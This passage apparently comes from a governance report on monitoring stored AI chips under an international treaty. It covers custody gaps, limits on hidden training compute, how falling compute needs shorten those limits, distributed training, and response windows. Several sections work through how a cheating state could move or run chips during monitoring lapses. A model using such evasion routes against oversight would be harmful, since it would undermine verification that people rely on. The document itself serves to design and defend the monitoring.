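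If a count then finds 55 genuine servers, inspectors can rule out theft and start again with a reliable baseline. But they still can't rule out that the servers did three-quarters of a run during the gap. The record should include that figure, because it would matter if the party later turned out to have a hidden site that could have done the rest.

The result also depends on which run the parties chose to guard against. If it was 10^26 FLOP, the limit for this store would be a month, and the chips could have secretly completed less than 1 per cent of the run in the same nine days. Counting the chips would then be enough to settle the matter.

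### How judgments go wrong

The easiest mistake is to count the gap from when the alarm was raised, because that is usually the first time recorded. Suppose a store of unplugged racks has a 12-hour limit. Its cameras fail at 22:00, a guard reports the failure at 07:00, and the cameras return at 16:00. Counted from the guard's report, the gap lasted nine hours and was within the limit. But the cameras were out for 18 hours, so custody was broken. A frozen camera can cause the same error if it keeps sending the last picture it took. The gap then starts at the last picture that inspectors can show was live, perhaps from a visible clock or a change in the light.

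Inspectors can also rely too much on one working device. Suppose that in the nine-day case without seals, the warehouse's power meter kept running and recorded almost no consumption. That would be good evidence that nobody ran the servers in the warehouse, but a cheat would have run them elsewhere. At Karaj, two cameras seemed intact, but even if inspectors had obtained the recordings, they would have seen only what those two cameras faced. A simple safeguard is to write down, before any failure, which chips and which kinds of misuse each device covers.

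Several short gaps can look harmless if different people judge them at different times. Suppose the crated store loses monitoring for 30 hours in each of four months. Each gap is under the 35-hour limit and could have hidden 23,000 chip-hours. If inspectors authenticate the servers after each gap, the fourth gap breaks custody because it brings the total to 92,000 chip-hours, over the yearly allowance of 84,000. Without those checks, the second gap breaks custody.

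*Changing the limit afterwards.* The parties should not change the limit to settle a gap that has already happened. They will be reluctant to declare a custody break, and there will usually be a respectable argument for avoiding one. In the nine-day case, the owner might say that the parties' real concern should be runs of 10^26 FLOP, or that no crew could empty the store as fast as the estimate assumes. Either argument might be right and might justify a new limit for future gaps. But if the new limit also applies to the past gap, it no longer constrains anyone, since an owner can always ask for a longer one. The rule also has to bind the accusing side, which might want to shorten a limit after a failure at a rival's store.

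The IAEA acknowledged that the attacks on Iran had created an unprecedented situation, and it was willing to adapt its inspections to Iran's security concerns. It still measured the delay in inspections against its usual one-month goal for highly enriched uranium.

Inspectors should recalculate the hidden computing when new evidence about the gap itself appears. For example, satellite images might show that the only road to the crated store was under water for the first eight days, so the crates could not have left by lorry until the ninth. Or somebody might find a camera's missing storage card, and the pictures might prove genuine. The parties could keep new evidence separate from changes to the limit by fixing each store's limit in writing, with the date from which it applies, and always using the limit in force when the gap began.

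## Revising the limit as chips and training methods improve

The 35-hour limit for 1,000 H100-equivalents in crates allows seven hours for handling and 28 for computing. The 28 hours will go out of date first, because they are the time the chips would need for a tenth of a 10^24 FLOP training run, and developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Once a third of 10^24 FLOP can produce the model that now takes the full amount, a lapse within the limit could allow three times as much useful training as the parties agreed to tolerate.

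### How fast the computing requirement falls

Scher and colleagues assume that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. This is one of their main reasons for proposing a ban on research into better training methods. Without a ban, the smallest clusters that inspectors had to watch would shrink by two-thirds each year, until ordinary consumer computers became dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, from a 2024 study that is probably also the source of the threefold figure. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold.

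Epoch AI's December 2025 estimate is about sixfold. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) derived it in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by placing 179 models on a single scale of ability, using their scores on 38 tests. They then compared models within three of Meta's Llama families. Models in a family share the same training methods and differ mainly in size, so comparing them shows how much ability extra computing adds. Ho and colleagues credited any further improvement in the leading models to better methods.

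The three families gave yearly falls of about four-, five- and twentyfold, and the full uncertainty range is from no fall to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues distrusted the twentyfold result but had no strong reason to drop it. Without it, the central estimate would be between four- and fivefold, close to the draft's figure.

The yearly rate may also depend on the size of the run. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement might fall faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, but they lacked the data to check. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that two changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023: the move from an older kind of neural network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help more in larger runs, so some of the measured progress may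 have come from growth in computing. If so, an agreement that capped training at 10^24 FLOP would also slow the fall in the requirement. The evidence for this is encouraging, but it is partly extrapolated and does not justify a longer limit.

Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues quote an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computing requirement by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Another discovery of that size would cut the 28 hours to less than four, perhaps with little warning. It is reasonable to plan for threefold progress a year if the research ban mostly works, and safer to plan for sixfold if it does not.

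### The 28 hours after one and two years

The table applies these rates to the crated store. The figures are illustrative and assume that the parties lower the forbidden run in line with progress. The last column adds the seven hours credited for handling, which is half the fastest estimate.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Computing allowed now | After one year | After two years | Gap limit after two years |
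|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 h | 28 h | 28 h | 35 h |
| Threefold | 28 h | 9.4 h | 3.1 h | 10 h |
| Sixfold | 28 h | 4.7 h | 47 min | just under 8 h |
| Sixtyfold | 28 h | 28 min | 28 s | 7 h |

The computing allowance shrinks towards zero, so the limit approaches the handling time and inspectors have less time to respond. Inspectors based in the country now have 20 hours to spare after a complete failure at this store. After one year, they would have about an hour at the threefold rate and would be too late at the sixfold rate.

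The yearly allowance for all of a party's stores has to shrink in the same proportion, from 84,000 chip-hours to about 9,400 after two years at the threefold rate, or 2,300 at the sixfold rate.

Small thefts become more serious too. At present, about 32 H100s could complete the forbidden run in a year. After two years of threefold annual improvement, four could do it, or half of one server. An undeclared set of 16 H100s, the largest the draft permits, would take two years to complete the run today, but 81 days by then. Extrapolating the trend, Barnett concludes that rules based on computing would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip could train a dangerous model. Long before that, a cheater would have little reason to risk using a monitored store.

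### Shorter handling times

Better training methods also reduce handling time, because a cheat needs fewer chips. In the store of 61 unplugged racks, the quickest way to hide a tenth of a run is now to remove about 42 racks, which takes 21 hours in total. After two years at the threefold rate, it would take 14 racks and about 16 hours. At the sixfold rate, it would take seven racks and 14 hours. The total cannot fall much below 13 hours, because even a single rack has to be transported, installed, tested and returned.

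New chips have a similar effect. If each rack had twice the capacity, the cheat's best choice today would be to take 29 racks, and the total would fall from 21 hours to 19. Chips already in storage don't get faster, so this matters only when newer ones arrive. The draft restricts research into better chips and lets the Executive Council cap production. These measures would slow the arrival of newer chips but wouldn't stop designs already in production.

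Standard racks would mainly help a cheating state prepare. If manufacturers settled on common dimensions and connectors, the state could prepare one hidden site for several generations of rack instead of a single model. Common parts might also shorten installation. If installation took two hours instead of six and a half, the fastest handling time for the 61 racks would fall from 19 hours to 14.5. Prepared sites would not shorten the fastest estimate further, because it already assumes a finished building with its networks in place.

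### Training spread over several locations

Companies already divide large runs between data centres with fast links. Researchers are also working on methods that need much less communication. In one, DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and the sites combine their results only occasionally. Barnett cites papers from 2025 and 2026, by frontier companies and smaller groups, that continue this work. One examines how well DiLoCo scales, and another presents a more resilient version. He treats large runs on small, untracked clusters as a danger that further advances would bring, not something people can already do.

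Methods for training across several sites would make a covert run easier to hide. Intelligence services could probably locate 60 racks in one building, which would draw about 8 MW and have the capacity of nearly 10,000 H100s. If the racks were divided among 12 sites, each site would draw about 0.7 MW and have the capacity of about 820 H100s, and it is unclear whether anybody would find them. The run would be somewhat slower because the sites would still have to exchange results.

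The effect on handling time is smaller. Several small sites would make it easier for a state to have crews work on every rack at once, because it would not need 60 crews in one hall. The central estimate of 52 hours might therefore fall by about 11 hours. The fastest estimate would barely change, because it already assumes that crews work on every rack at once.

The draft counts chips as one cluster if the links between servers exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if the chips are networked to do a job together. Inspectors can check a cable's speed but would struggle to show that several small clusters were working together over slow cables. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, reducing their permitted size, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though he concedes that a competent adversary might evade the providers. For stored chips,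 the yearly allowance is the best protection because it applies to chip-hours whether or not the chips worked together.

### A response window measured in months

Growth in computing also affects how long governments have to react to cheating. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models this with a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by absorbing what the leader has discovered. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to absorb, so it takes 12 months to catch up instead of six.

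If both countries pause, their abilities stay fixed, but their stock of chips keeps doubling every six months. Gan assumes diminishing returns, so their research capacity doubles only once a year. A follower that secretly resumed work at the beginning of the pause would catch up in 12 months. It would take 8.61 months if it resumed after a year, or 5.74 months if it resumed after two years. Gan treats this catch-up time, minus any delay in restarting the leader's programme, as the leader's *response window*.

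A shorter window requires more monitoring, because inspectors have less time to find a secret programme. In the model, each country gains 1.5 units from cooperating instead of racing, and monitoring that yields one expected finding a month costs 27 units. Neither country will therefore accept monitoring that yields more than about one expected finding every 18 months. That much monitoring deters cheating only while the window is at least 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time drops below this in month 18.9, after which the countries would no longer both choose to cooperate.

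The date depends heavily on the inputs. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation could last until month 31.8, and if monitoring cost twice as much, cooperation could never begin. If computing doubled every three months, the date would be month 10.9. Gan calls the calibration illustrative and concedes that there is no evidence to guide the values he gives to national survival and strategic control. He takes the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. He also assumes that every finding is true and public.

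Gan makes two other assumptions that matter for a chip agreement. He assumes that the stock of chips grows regardless of the pause, whereas the MIRI draft would allow the parties to cap production. If the stock stopped growing, the follower's catch-up time would stop shrinking. He also assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it, but in his simulation, a leader that waits out a 36-month pause still reaches the final milestone first.

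### What the response window changes

The response window applies to a rival's secret programme wherever it is, while a gap limit applies to a single store. If switched on, a store of 10,000 chips could complete about 150 runs of 10^24 FLOP in 5.74 months, so a response window of months does not justify months without cameras. Shortening a gap limit from 35 hours to ten would add almost nothing to a response window of half a year.

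The window matters more for what happens after a gap. In Gan's example, a secret advance starts in month 12 and inspectors detect it ten months later. This would meet a one-year standard, but the follower would have overtaken the leader after 8.61 months. Likewise, a custody break would be useless as a warning if inspectors left it unresolved for most of a year. Under the draft, a party that receives a formal complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days, but the later stages have no fixed deadline. The parties should add one and shorten it as the window shrinks.

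The shrinking window also affects routine counts. A month between counts is a twelfth of the window at the start of Gan's pause and more than a sixth after two years. Inspectors would then have to count about every two weeks to keep the original proportion.

Growth in the stock of chips also shortens the gap limit directly if some of the new chips go into storage. A store that grew at the rate Gan assumes would go from 1,000 to 16,000 H100-equivalents in two years. Its 28 hours of computing would then shrink to less than two, even if training methods did not improve.

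### What should trigger a review

Several events would make a limit wrong, and the Technical Body could recalculate it whenever one of them happens.

| Event | What to recalculate | Likely effect on the limit |
|---|---|---|
| The parties lower a training threshold | Size of the forbidden run | Shorter |
| Tests show that models of the same size have become much more capable | The threshold, then the limit | Shorter |
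| Newer chips enter a store, or its capacity grows by a quarter | Run time and handling time | Shorter |
| A timed removal trial gives a new fastest time | Handling time | Shorter or longer |
| A year passes with none of these | All inputs | Usually shorter |

The choice of a quarter is a judgement. The draft already provides for the necessary tests, because it lets the Technical Body require evaluations of models trained within the permitted range and use the results to revise the thresholds. The register that each party updates every 90 days would show when a store had grown. Removal trials are more likely than any other event to lengthen a limit.

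### Frequent revision and stability

The case against frequent revision is strong. Owners choose buildings and equipment to fit a limit, and a cut from 35 hours to ten could leave inspectors based too far away to arrive in time. Every change would also reopen negotiations between rivals, who might suspect each other of adjusting the rule to their own advantage. Scher and colleagues want a high bar for major revisions partly because overzealous officials could otherwise impose misguided restrictions.

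But the draft's regular review conferences take place only every three years, which Scher and colleagues accept may be too long. Over three years, the crated store's 28 hours of computing would shrink to about one hour at the threefold rate and eight minutes at the sixfold rate. The Technical Body's director can change training thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. Either the United States or China could therefore keep an outdated limit in place by refusing to change it.

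A schedule written into the agreement would avoid this. For the crated store, it might set 35 hours in the first year, 16 in the second and 10 in the third, based on the threefold rate. Each reduction would take effect unless the parties agreed to suspend it, which they could do if tests showed slower progress. Owners would know years ahead when they needed to add barriers or bring inspectors closer, and the emergency power would remain available for a sudden discovery.

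Where computing time makes up little of a store's limit, the parties could leave it out from the start and allow only the credited handling time. This would cut the limit from 12 hours to nine and a half for the 61 unplugged racks, and from 45 minutes to 30 for the large installed hall. Better training methods would then not directly affect either limit. The racks' limit would still need an occasional cut as cheats needed fewer racks, but it would not have to go below about six and a half hours unless trials showed that crews could work faster. A schedule suits small crated stores better, because leaving out computing time would immediately cut the crated store's limit from 35 hours to seven, which is needlessly strict while 1,000 chips still need 28 hours for a tenth of a run.
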